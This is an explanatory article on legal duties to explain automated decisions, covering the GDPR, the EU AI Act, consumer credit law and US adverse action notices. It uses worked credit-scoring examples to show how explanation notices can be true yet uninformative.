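# Explanations of automated decisions that satisfy the law but do not say how the decision was made

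## Which laws require an explanation of an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely makes, without anyone properly weighing the case. For example, a bank's software refuses a loan, a platform's filter suspends an account, or a ranking tool drops a job application. Several laws require the organisation responsible to tell the person why or how the decision came about. Such a requirement is an explanation duty, and the text the organisation sends to meet it is a notice. Many notices consist of a standard phrase or a list of the kinds of data used, which can satisfy the law even if the reader can't work out what decided the case. This is partly because of how the duties are worded. They differ considerably in whom they bind, when they apply and how much they require.

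### From data to outcome

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how these decisions are usually made: an organisation collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome.

A hypothetical lender starts every applicant at 700 points and approves those who finish with at least 620. Its model subtracts 30 points for each payment missed in the last two years, 40 for using more than half of an existing credit limit, 25 for less than a year at the current address and 20 for a recent credit application elsewhere. Real models have more inputs, which often interact. The lender refuses two applicants. One has missed three payments and finishes with 610. The other has never missed a payment, but she finishes with 615 because she uses most of her credit limit, moved house within the past year and applied for a card last month.

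The lender could now explain its system by saying that the score reflects payment history, use of existing credit, time at the address and recent applications, and by giving the weight of each. Or it could explain a single decision by saying that three missed payments lowered this applicant's score by 90 points, when he could lose only 80 and still qualify. Computer scientists call the first kind of explanation "global" and the second "local". The two can differ on which factor matters most. In an example from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), a model puts half its weight on income across all cases, but credit history decides a particular one.

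With a points table this simple, the full global explanation would be enough, since anyone who had the table and their own data could do the arithmetic. That isn't true of a large neural network, and companies tend to treat the exact weights as trade secrets. So it matters which kind of explanation a law requires, and the statutes are often unclear about this.

Different companies can also carry out different steps of an automated decision. A credit bureau may produce the score and a bank may apply the threshold, in which case neither may know fully how the decision was made.

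### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. As Rijo sets out, such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

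Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR contain the information duties. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the controller to give information unprompted, Article 13 when it collects data from the person and Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask at any time. All three require the controller, in the same words, to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with its significance and likely consequences for the person. An organisation normally sends an Article 13 notice before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe the system. Only a request under Article 15 can come after the decision.

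In 2017 legal scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR gives people a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it gives only a limited right to be informed about the system, because only recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, explicitly mentions an explanation of the decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is "meaningful" only if it lets people use their other rights, and that this amounts to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that there is such a right.

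The word "solely" limits the GDPR duty most. European data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that a token human review does not take a decision outside Article 22, so a decision is still covered if an employee simply approves every score. The Court widened the scope further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. That brought credit bureaus under the duty as well as lenders. The duty still does not cover decisions in which a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence.

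The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Rijo reports that the new provisions permit significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless the decisions involve sensitive categories of data.

### Consumer credit in the EU

Article 18(8) of the recast Consumer Credit Directive requires creditors to explain, if the consumer asks, any creditworthiness assessment that "involves" automated processing of personal data. Górski notes that this is much broader than the GDPR's "solely". The duty applies even when a human makes the final decision. The explanation must be "clear and comprehensible" and cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and request a review.

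The phrase "effects on the decision" seems to mean what the processing did in the particular case. The GDPR instead refers to consequences for the person, which a company can describe in general terms (for example, that the person may be refused credit). Górski nevertheless finds the content of the right "anything but clear", and notes that the wording is close enough to the GDPR's for courts to apply their reading of one to the other.

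This is the newest duty in force. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and its provisions apply from 20 November 2026. The directive binds creditors through those national laws, so the exact text a bank must follow varies by country.

### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these provisions with "right to explanation" in its title. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations; neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's opening position contained anything like it. The duty to explain falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, not the company that built it. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according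 to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation when three conditions hold. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, it must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person's own view is enough to meet the third condition. Annex III includes systems used in school admissions and exam marking, hiring and dismissal, public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, emergency dispatch, policing and asylum. Article 86 applies to every entry in the annex except critical infrastructure.

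Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of the AI system, but recital 171 narrows this to decisions based mainly on that output. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that the phrase must cover more than the GDPR's "solely", because otherwise the article would add nothing. They read it as including any use of the output that can by its nature substantially influence the result. On this reading, an employer whose staff choose from a machine-ranked shortlist would owe an explanation.

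Paragraph 3 limits this right considerably, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. Górski concludes that in credit scoring the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical effect "in the shadow" of the GDPR's. That leaves mostly decisions outside consumer credit that a person makes with heavy help from a machine. Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that the SCHUFA judgment, by widening Article 22, had already removed much of the need for a separate right.

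Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, but there are not yet any high-risk systems for it to apply to. The amending regulation of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed neither that date nor Article 86. It did postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows. Section 1 contains Article 6, the rule that makes a system "high-risk". According to a Council of the European Union working document on the proposed amendments, no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, even though duties elsewhere in the Act, such as Article 86, may already apply.

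A claimant would probably struggle to argue that the words "listed in Annex III" identify the systems without reference to Article 6. The heading of Annex III refers back to Article 6, and Wendehorst and Dorffner report that most commentators already read Article 86 subject to the limits in Article 6, because the text of Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. According to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, if one unit was lawfully sold before the December 2027 date, later copies of the same model are also exempt. Read literally, this would let a private employer keep using an unaltered screening tool that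 was on the market before that date without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

### Online platforms

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has generally applied since 17 February 2024, covers content moderation. If a hosting service removes or demotes a user's content, cuts off payments or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms, it must send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it. The service must also disclose any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision.

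Article 17 requires the service to provide a statement of reasons whether a human moderator or a classifier made the decision, even if the user does not request one. If a classifier made the decision, the service must disclose this and the rule the post broke, but Article 17 does not expressly require it to explain how the classifier reached its result.

### The United States

The United States began requiring explanations decades earlier, for credit decisions. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. A creditor that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send the applicant an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or says the applicant may ask for them. A statement of reasons is sufficient only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the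 statement to give the principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the decision. The regulation's official commentary and sample forms influence what lenders send.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when someone, such as a lender, landlord, insurer or employer, takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, the file that a credit bureau or background-check company keeps on a person. They must name the company that supplied the report and tell the person how to get a free copy and dispute errors. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose it and the key factors that lowered it, normally no more than four. These factors explain the score but not necessarily the decision. For example, if a lender refuses an applicant with a respectable score because of her income, the factors that lowered her score do not explain the refusal.

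Both Acts apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Some state laws will apply specifically to automated decisions. Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Rijo reports that businesses in California must begin complying with that state's rules on automated decision-making technology on the same day.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | Trigger | Key words | In force in December 2026? |
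|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 | Controller | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditor | Credit assessment involving automated processing; on request | "clear and comprehensible" explanation | Yes, since 20 November |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Decision based on a high-risk system's output; on request | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Formally; in practice from 2 December 2027 |
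| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting service | Restriction of content, payments or an account | "clear and specific statement of reasons" | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditor | Credit refused or terms worsened | "specific reasons" | Yes |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | User of a consumer report | Adverse action based at least partly on the report | "key factors" behind a score | Yes |

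### What counts as meaningful, clear or specific

None of these texts provides a way to tell whether an explanation is meaningful, clear or specific enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act caps the number of factors listed at four but sets no standard for what each must convey, so "payment history" and "three payments missed since March" each count as one factor.

Górski lists the accounts of the "logic" that a creditor might offer, to show how much room there is for interpretation. The least detailed says only that an AI system took part. More detailed accounts describe where the system sits in the company's procedure, the data fed into it, how those data affect results in general, and how they affected this result. The most detailed gives the mathematical formulae themselves. All of these are in some sense about the logic involved. The most detailed would also be unclear to most readers,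 so asking for more information does not by itself fix the problem.

The laws come closest to a measure of an adequate explanation when they state its purpose. The Digital Services Act requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", and precise enough to let the user make effective use of the available routes of appeal. Recital 171 of the AI Act similarly calls for an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights. A stated purpose is a more promising standard than an adjective alone, because one can at least ask whether a given notice would help someone appeal. But neither law sets out how to check whether an explanation helps, or how much help is enough.

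BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, asks for official guidelines on Article 86 for this reason in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It warns that without them the right risks becoming "a purely formal obligation". The July 2026 amendments revised the list of guidelines that the European Commission must write for the AI Act. The revised entries cover the requirements for high-risk systems, the duties of the companies that supply and use them, and the overlap with product safety law, but not Article 86.

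## How can an explanation be true and still say nothing?

Every statement in a notice can be true while the person who receives it learns nothing about their own case. In an invented example, a bank scores credit card applicants with a model that gives at most 667 points, and approves anyone who reaches 640. The model deducts points for missed payments, a short credit history, high card balances and recent credit enquiries (the checks lenders make when someone applies to borrow). One applicant has a long credit history and has never missed a payment, but she loses 40 points for high balances and 15 for recent enquiries. The bank refuses her because she scores 612.

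The bank could send her any of these six notices, all of them true.

| Notice | Wording | What she learns | What she can check or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome restated | "You did not meet our criteria for this card." | Nothing beyond the refusal | Nothing |
| Data list | "We considered your payment history, length of credit history, card balances and recent enquiries." | Which records the bank used | All four records, for errors |
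| System description | "A statistical model awards points for information in your credit file. We approve applicants who reach a set total." | That a model and a cut-off produced the decision | Nothing specific to her |
| Broad reason | "Your credit record." | That something in her credit file counted against her | The whole file, for errors |
| Enquiries only | "Too many recent credit enquiries." | One factor that cost her points | Whether the enquiries are really hers; she can stop applying for a while |
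| Full account | "You scored 612 and needed 640. High card balances cost you 40 points and recent enquiries 15. Lower balances that recovered 30 points would bring you to 642." | Both causes, their size and the gap | Both records and the arithmetic; she can pay down her cards |

Even the weaker notices have some use. She at least knows from the data list where an error could be, although two of the four records did her no harm. She learns from the system description that a machine was involved, and some of her GDPR rights depend on that. But both notices describe the bank's procedure without connecting it to the decision to refuse her.

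The enquiries notice is specific, and she can check it against her credit file. Suppose she acts on it and applies for no more credit until the old enquiries stop counting. She gets her 15 points back, reaches 627, and the bank refuses her again. The vaguer "your credit record" might have helped her more, because it would have given her a reason to look at her balances too.

The full account includes a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It also offers recourse, meaning a change she can make that would reverse the decision. But it leaves out how much debt she must repay to recover 30 points. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that one action can change several of a model's inputs at once. If she clears her cards with a new loan,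 the loan application adds an enquiry, and she may lose some of the points she has just regained.

### Generic, incomplete, unfaithful, unintelligible

Suppose a second applicant has no card debt but loses 60 points for missed payments and scores 607. The bank could send him the same restated outcome, data list, system description or broad reason. A notice that would read the same for people whose decisions had different causes is a generic explanation, or boilerplate. The data list is a common type called category-level disclosure, which gives the kinds of data used but not how they affected the decision.

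The enquiries notice is specific enough that the bank couldn't truthfully send it to him. It is also informative, because it rules out some of the ways the bank could have reached the refusal. But it is incomplete. Every short explanation omits something, but this one omits the deduction for balances, without which she would have scored 652 and got the card.

All six notices are faithful, meaning that what they do say accurately reflects what the model did with her case. If the bank had blamed a short credit history, the notice would have been unfaithful, but she couldn't have told from the text, because a false reason can be as specific and readable as a true one. In 2021 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued a large financial-technology lender. *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices*, an article by the compliance vendor Asurity, says the agency alleged that nearly 72,000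 of the lender's notices misstated the principal reasons for refusal.

An unintelligible explanation contains the answer in a form the reader can't use. A bank that used a neural network, for example, could send a loan applicant the network's weights. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish "inscrutable" models, which are too complex for people to follow, from "nonintuitive" ones, which rest on patterns that people can follow but can't make sense of. Simpler wording helps only with inscrutable models. A car owner can read "age of automobile" as a reason for refusal and still have no idea what it has to do with repaying a loan. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the GDPR, even legal experts found the technical explanations hard to understand.

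### Permitted, forbidden or unsettled

US credit law permits some notices that explain little or nothing. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on Regulation B's notice rules, a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". So the bank could lawfully tell the applicant "card balances; recent enquiries" without giving the amounts or saying whether they were too high or too low. It could even just restate the outcome, provided it told her she may ask for the reasons.

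She would probably guess that her balances were too high rather than too low, but with other factors a guess could be wrong. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their current job over people who have stayed for five or more. An applicant given the reason "length of employment" by that lender can't tell whether they started the job too recently or stayed too long.

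Other notices are forbidden, but nobody challenges them. The commentary bars a creditor from leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, and 40 of the 55 points the applicant lost were for her balances. A notice that cites enquiries but omits balances would therefore break the rule. But she would have no reason to suspect a breach, and an examiner would find it only by comparing the notice with the score behind the decision.

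Banks also still send notices that break the law in more obvious ways. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Compliance Violations in 2023* lists failures in adverse action notices among the violations the Federal Reserve cited most often that year. Today's General Counsel's *Federal Reserve Highlights Fair Credit Reporting Act Compliance Pitfalls* (2025) reports that in a July 2025 webinar, Federal Reserve examiners again described frequent failures to give specific enough reasons. A ranking of violations can't show what share of all notices are unlawful.

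Sometimes the law is unsettled. Suppose a lender's model uses data on where people shop, and its notice gives the reason as "purchasing history". The CFPB took the view in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that a reason from the sample checklist suffices only if it is specific and was a principal reason. JD Supra's *Creditors Using AI Underwriting Must Provide Specific Reasons for Adverse Action* explains that a lender relying on shopping data would have had to add details such as the type of shop or the goods bought. The agency withdrew its circulars on this subject on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty to give specific reasons stayed in place, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A court could still find "purchasing history" too vague, but lenders can no longer rely on the circulars to tell them whether it is.

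If the law permits a notice that doesn't say how the decision was made, legislators or rule-writers would have to change the rules. If the law forbids the notice, examiners can act against it, and if the law is unsettled, a court has to decide.

### Why organisations send them

The bank in the example already holds everything it needs for the full account. It also has several reasons to send less.

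One reason to use a fixed list of phrases is scale. The 2021 lawsuit involved 72,000 notices, which gives some idea of how many a single lender can send. With a fixed list, lawyers approve each phrase once and software produces the notices. Barocas and colleagues list this automation as one advantage of explanations that name only a few factors. Such explanations also let a firm keep its model as complex as it likes.

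Liability also gives creditors a reason to say less. Under Appendix C of Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a creditor that properly uses the sample forms satisfies the duty to give reasons. Extra detail brings no such protection and adds risks. If the bank tells the applicant that 30 more points would be enough and then retrains its model, she may pay down her cards and be refused again. Sandra Wachter and colleagues have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so the bank would have to approve her anyway. That would make the explanation more valuable to her, but it would also give a cautious lawyer a good reason to keep counterfactuals out of the notice.

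A lender may also want to protect its model from competitors. One full account reveals only two deductions and a cut-off. The risk grows with the number of explanations, and Barocas and colleagues accept that offering people many different counterfactuals could eventually reveal the model. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that secrecy serves the public only where a developer couldn't otherwise recover its investment. The case for secrecy is therefore weak for a public body that built its own system or paid a contractor to build one, and stronger for a bank competing with other lenders.

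Courts have given trade secrets varying weight. Górski notes that US courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, where there was a separate rationale for the decision. In the EU, a company that relies on secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. SmarterArticles reports that the Court of Justice set out this procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and that it also covers other people's protected data. Such data are an obstacle if an explanation relies on comparison, such as showing a refused applicant the file of a similar customer who got a card, but they are no reason to withhold how her own balances affected the decision.

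The fear of gaming is that people who know the rules will raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure seriously increases this risk only if four conditions hold together:

- The score is a loose enough measure of what the organisation cares about to leave room for manipulation.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
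- The change raises their score without making them any more deserving of approval.

Paying down card balances usually fails the last condition, because someone with less debt tends to be a safer borrower. Spacing out credit applications comes closer to gaming, since it takes little effort and leaves the person's finances unchanged. If the bank were worried about gaming, it would have more reason to hide the enquiries than the balances, but the enquiries notice discloses the enquiries and hides the balances.

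Cofone and Strandburg also warn that organisations can cite the risk of gaming and the need for trade secrecy to hide bias, inefficiency or neglect. New York City's school officials, for instance, give both reasons for not disclosing how the admissions lottery works. Their argument is mainly about incentives. It gives regulators grounds to ask for proof of a secrecy claim, but does not show that any particular claim is insincere.

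### Symbolic compliance

Sociologists of law have an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone hiding anything. In *Working Law* (2016), Lauren Edelman asked why so much workplace inequality remained fifty years after the US Civil Rights Act. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out her answer as a sequence. A legislature passes a vague law, which companies can partly satisfy through procedures. The lawyers and personnel staff who interpret the law treat it as a litigation risk, which they try to reduce with policies, training, complaints procedures and paperwork. Employees with grievances then go through the company's own channels, which can discourage them from suing. Judges first mention these structures, later treat them as evidence, and finally accept their mere existence as a sign that the company didn't discriminate.

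Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process in which the organisations a law is supposed to regulate end up defining what it means. She called the result symbolic compliance. Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and vendors' executives, attended industry conferences and watched product demonstrations. His later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation.

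Explanation duties fit the beginning of this sequence well. *Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay that applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, identifies three contributing factors: ambiguous law, legal intermediaries, and a lack of clear outcome measures. "Meaningful" and "specific" are ambiguous terms. Compliance staff and software vendors act as intermediaries between the statute and the notice. A bank can easily count how many notices it sent within Regulation B's 30-day limit, but it has no comparable figure for how many recipients learned why it refused them.

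The later stages fit less well. Federal Reserve examiners cite banks for giving vague reasons, and the EU's Court of Justice did not accept trade secrecy as a blanket excuse. In US credit, the official commentary itself permits "length of residence" as a reason, so companies didn't have to weaken the rule to use it. Waldman himself considers the process in privacy law incomplete and reversible.

There is little evidence about motive. Waldman's fieldwork covers privacy compliance broadly, not how lenders word their refusals, and he stresses that many privacy professionals earnestly want to follow the law. He attributes the harm largely to treating compliance as risk management, which people can do in good faith. Some scholars also think he is too harsh on corporate privacy work as a whole. Daniel Solove, who interviewed him for the blog TeachPrivacy, takes many of his criticisms seriously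 but considers many corporate privacy programmes generally good.

Many explanations may say little because they are hard to write well. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which developers designed explanations for the users of an automated system. Almost all of them failed the requirement to use plain language. Only four explanations of individual decisions met an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13), and no participant met it for both an individual decision and the system as a whole. More detailed policy wording made little difference, but enforcement raised compliance with almost every requirement. These participants presumably had no trade secrets to protect or lawsuits to fear, so poor explanations evidently don't require a bad motive. But the effect of enforcement suggests that effort matters as well as skill. A bank that is hiding how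 its model works could send the same list of data as a bank that can't describe it, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which kind of bank sent it.

### The case for standard wording

Short standard reasons are better defended as informative than as convenient for the sender. A bank could take "Card balances too high; too many recent enquiries" from a fixed list and send it to thousands of people. If it sent those eight words only to people for whom they were true, each applicant would still learn both causes of the refusal.

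This is close to what Congress wanted. The legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote gives examples of what a refused applicant should learn: a short residence in the area, a recent change of job, or over-extended finances. These reasons fit on a form, but a model may have hundreds of inputs, and a notice that suggested changing each one would overwhelm most readers. The official commentary on Regulation B similarly says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

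Fixed phrases also make cases easier to compare. If every applicant with the same problem gets the same words, a regulator can count the reasons and see whether one group receives some of them unusually often. That is much harder with thousands of individually written letters.

Detailed advice can also be worse than a bare reason. The bank doesn't know whether the applicant is ill, about to have a child or planning to return to college, so it can't know which change would suit her. Barocas and colleagues describe a paradox: to respect her autonomy by tailoring its advice, the bank would have to collect more information about her private life. Advice based on the easiest change can also leave out the characteristics that counted most against an applicant, if those are hard or impossible to change. A lender free to choose its advice can serve its own profit, for example by telling an applicant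 how to qualify for a high-interest loan but not for a cheaper one. It would have less room to do this if it had to choose from a fixed list by a fixed rule.

These are good arguments for brevity and consistency, but they don't justify the restated outcome or the data list, which are just as short and give her far less information. They also don't justify leaving out the direction, since "card balances too high" is only two words longer than "card balances". A fixed list can also go out of date. Regulation B's forms predate models that use shopping data, and a lender whose real reason isn't on the form should write it in, though ticking the nearest box is less work.

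Even with two well-chosen phrases, the applicant would know only that her balances and her enquiries had both lowered her score. She would not know that lowering her balances could be enough to get the card, or that waiting for the enquiries to stop counting would not be enough.

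## How does a US credit refusal become a few standard phrases?

A US lender usually produces the reasons in a credit refusal letter, called an adverse action notice, in four steps. A model first scores the applicant. The lender then ranks the factors that lowered the score most and matches each one to a reason code, which is a standard phrase from a fixed list, such as "length of residence". Finally, it prints the top few codes in the notice, usually no more than four.

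The card applicant who scored 612 needed 640. The bank's computer records that she lost 40 points for card balances and 15 for recent enquiries. The bank leaves both numbers out of its refusal letter and may mention only one of the two factors.

### What Regulation B requires

Under Regulation B, a creditor can't just tell the applicant that it followed its internal standards or policies, or that she failed to reach a qualifying score. "You did not meet our criteria for this card" would not be a sufficient reason, and neither would "you scored 612 and needed 640" on its own.

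Under the official CFPB commentary, the reasons a creditor gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and it can't leave out any that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against her. The regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but the commentary suggests giving no more than four, and in practice lenders treat that as a limit.

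The commentary also covers decisions with several stages. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored some of the same factors. If her score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the creditor must name that fact. The commentary is much stricter about whether the reasons are true than about how much the applicant can learn from them.

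### Two ways to rank the same deductions

The commentary describes two methods for choosing the principal reasons, both dating from 1982. In each, the bank finds the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of other applicants. One method uses the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

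Suppose applicants who just pass lose on average 26 points for balances and none for enquiries, while applicants as a whole lose 20 for balances and 5 for enquiries.

| Comparison group | Average loss, balances | Average loss, enquiries | Her gap, balances | Her gap, enquiries | Listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 26 | 0 | 40 − 26 = 14 | 15 − 0 = 15 | Enquiries |
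| All applicants | 20 | 5 | 40 − 20 = 20 | 15 − 5 = 10 | Balances |

Her file, the model and the refusal are the same in both rows. The commentary accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results to either of them. Since the two methods can give different results, a lender has a lot of discretion.

With only two factors, the order hardly matters as long as the bank prints both. The bank would struggle to justify leaving out balances because they came second by one point. But the commentary has no rule for separating principal reasons from minor ones, and a lender whose model has fifty factors must leave most out. The choice of comparison group can then determine which factors the applicant hears about.

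Neither method tests which factor would have changed the decision. Only the deduction for balances was large enough to change it on its own, yet the first method ranks enquiries first, because people who barely pass also tend to have high balances, so hers look fairly ordinary by comparison. The second method can go wrong in a similar way. If the average applicant lost 45 points for balances, she would count as better than average on the factor that lost her the most points.

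Barocas and colleagues see some merit in this kind of comparison. It identifies where an applicant looks weakest, and she may be entitled to know what the lender held against her even if she can't fix it. A counterfactual explanation is meant instead to help her qualify next time. They also doubt whether lenders use the commentary's methods, since neither the law nor the industry makes clear how firms pick their reasons.

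### When there is no points table

With a points table, the bank can see how many points an applicant lost on each factor. It can't do this if the effect of one factor depends on another, as often happens in machine-learning models. Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, propose a method for such models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022).

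Their method starts with a reference applicant the model would approve. The lender replaces the reference applicant's values with the refused applicant's, one factor at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the model's output. The change can depend on the order of the replacements, so the lender averages it over every possible order. That average is the factor's share of the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants, and the shares add up to the whole difference. The idea comes from Lloyd Shapley's game theory work on dividing a team's winnings among its members.

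For a model with two factors, the share of the first is

$$E_1=\tfrac12\big[f(x_1^D,x_2^D)-f(x_1^A,x_2^D)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(x_1^D,x_2^A)-f(x_1^A,x_2^A)\big]$$

where *f* is the model's output, *D* marks the values of the declined applicant and *A* those of the approved one.

Suppose the bank replaces its points table with a model in which high balances alone lower the score by 20 points and recent enquiries alone lower it by 5, but the two together lower it by 55. If the bank changes balances first, balances account for 20 points and enquiries for the other 35. If it changes enquiries first, enquiries account for 5 and balances for 50. The averages are 35 for balances and 20 for enquiries, so the letter lists balances first. A lender with 20 factors would need to evaluate the model about a million times per applicant. Nair and colleagues still consider this manageable, but they recommend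 merging related factors for larger models.

The lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly use a reference applicant with the best or nearly the best possible values on every factor. They suggest that a median might be more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which would show her the smallest changes she needs to make. However, this point differs from person to person, which they think could make it hard to explain to many customers.

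Their own example shows how much this choice can matter. They trained a neural network on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers and set it to refuse anyone with more than a 25% chance of default. They then compared a refused applicant, whose chance was 29.4%, with a reference applicant whose chance was only 1.6%. They attributed 59% of the difference to the age of the applicant's oldest credit account and 36% to credit enquiries, and concluded that these were the two important factors.

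This applicant only just missed approval. The method works in log-odds, which are found by dividing the chance of default by the chance of no default and taking the logarithm. On that scale the applicant was 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the limit. The three enquiries made in the past year contributed 1.01. If each contributed about a third of that, one fewer enquiry would have been enough for approval. A letter based on this ranking would still list credit age first, which an applicant can improve only by waiting.

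Splitting a joint effect between factors is also a choice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a case in which this splitting keeps the most consequential factors off the notice.

### From factor to phrase

Once the bank has its ranking, it has to put the reasons into words. Form C-1 in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is a checklist of 23 standard reasons, followed by a line marked "Other". It includes "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report", but nothing about card balances. The nearest entry is "Excessive obligations in relation to income", which would be wrong for this applicant because the bank's model doesn't use her income.

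A bank that used only the printed reasons could therefore send her the incomplete notice that mentions enquiries alone. Under the appendix, a creditor doesn't comply by ticking "the closest identifiable factor" and must either add the real factor to the form or write it in under "Other". In the appendix's example, a lender that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

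The official sample forms also vary in how much they convey. Form C-1 lists "Length of employment", while Form C-2 has a line for employment that "is not of sufficient length to qualify". Only the wording in C-2 makes clear that the employment was too short, but a lender is free to use the wording in C-1.

More detail is lost when one phrase covers several of a model's inputs. In Nair and colleagues' simulation, a second refused applicant had several late accounts, which the model measured in three overlapping ways. Ranked separately, these measures would have taken three of the top four places. Merged, they became one factor that accounted for 76% of the difference, with credit age second. Merging seems sensible here, since few people would want to read about the same problem three times, but if one of the three records contained an error, the applicant wouldn't know which to check.

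The same letter may contain a second list, required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, of the key factors behind a credit bureau's score. Under the commentary, this list doesn't satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for the refusal. Both lists appear on the same sheet on Form C-1, so the applicant could read similar phrases in each without realising that one concerns the bank's decision and the other the bureau's score. The form also gives the bureau's contact details and a warning that the bureau can't tell her why the bank refused her.

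### What the applicant has to assume

Even if the letter she receives lists both factors, whether she can use it depends on several things it doesn't mention. Barocas and colleagues call these "hidden assumptions", and they apply to counterfactual explanations as well as to principal reasons.

Changing one factor can change others, though readers naturally assume it won't. This can happen when someone clears card debt with a new loan. Barocas and colleagues give another example, a man whose lender tells him to increase his income. If he finds a better-paid job, his income rises but his length of employment drops to zero, and a model that scores both may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise at his current job, both improve, and he may need a smaller raise than the explanation suggested.

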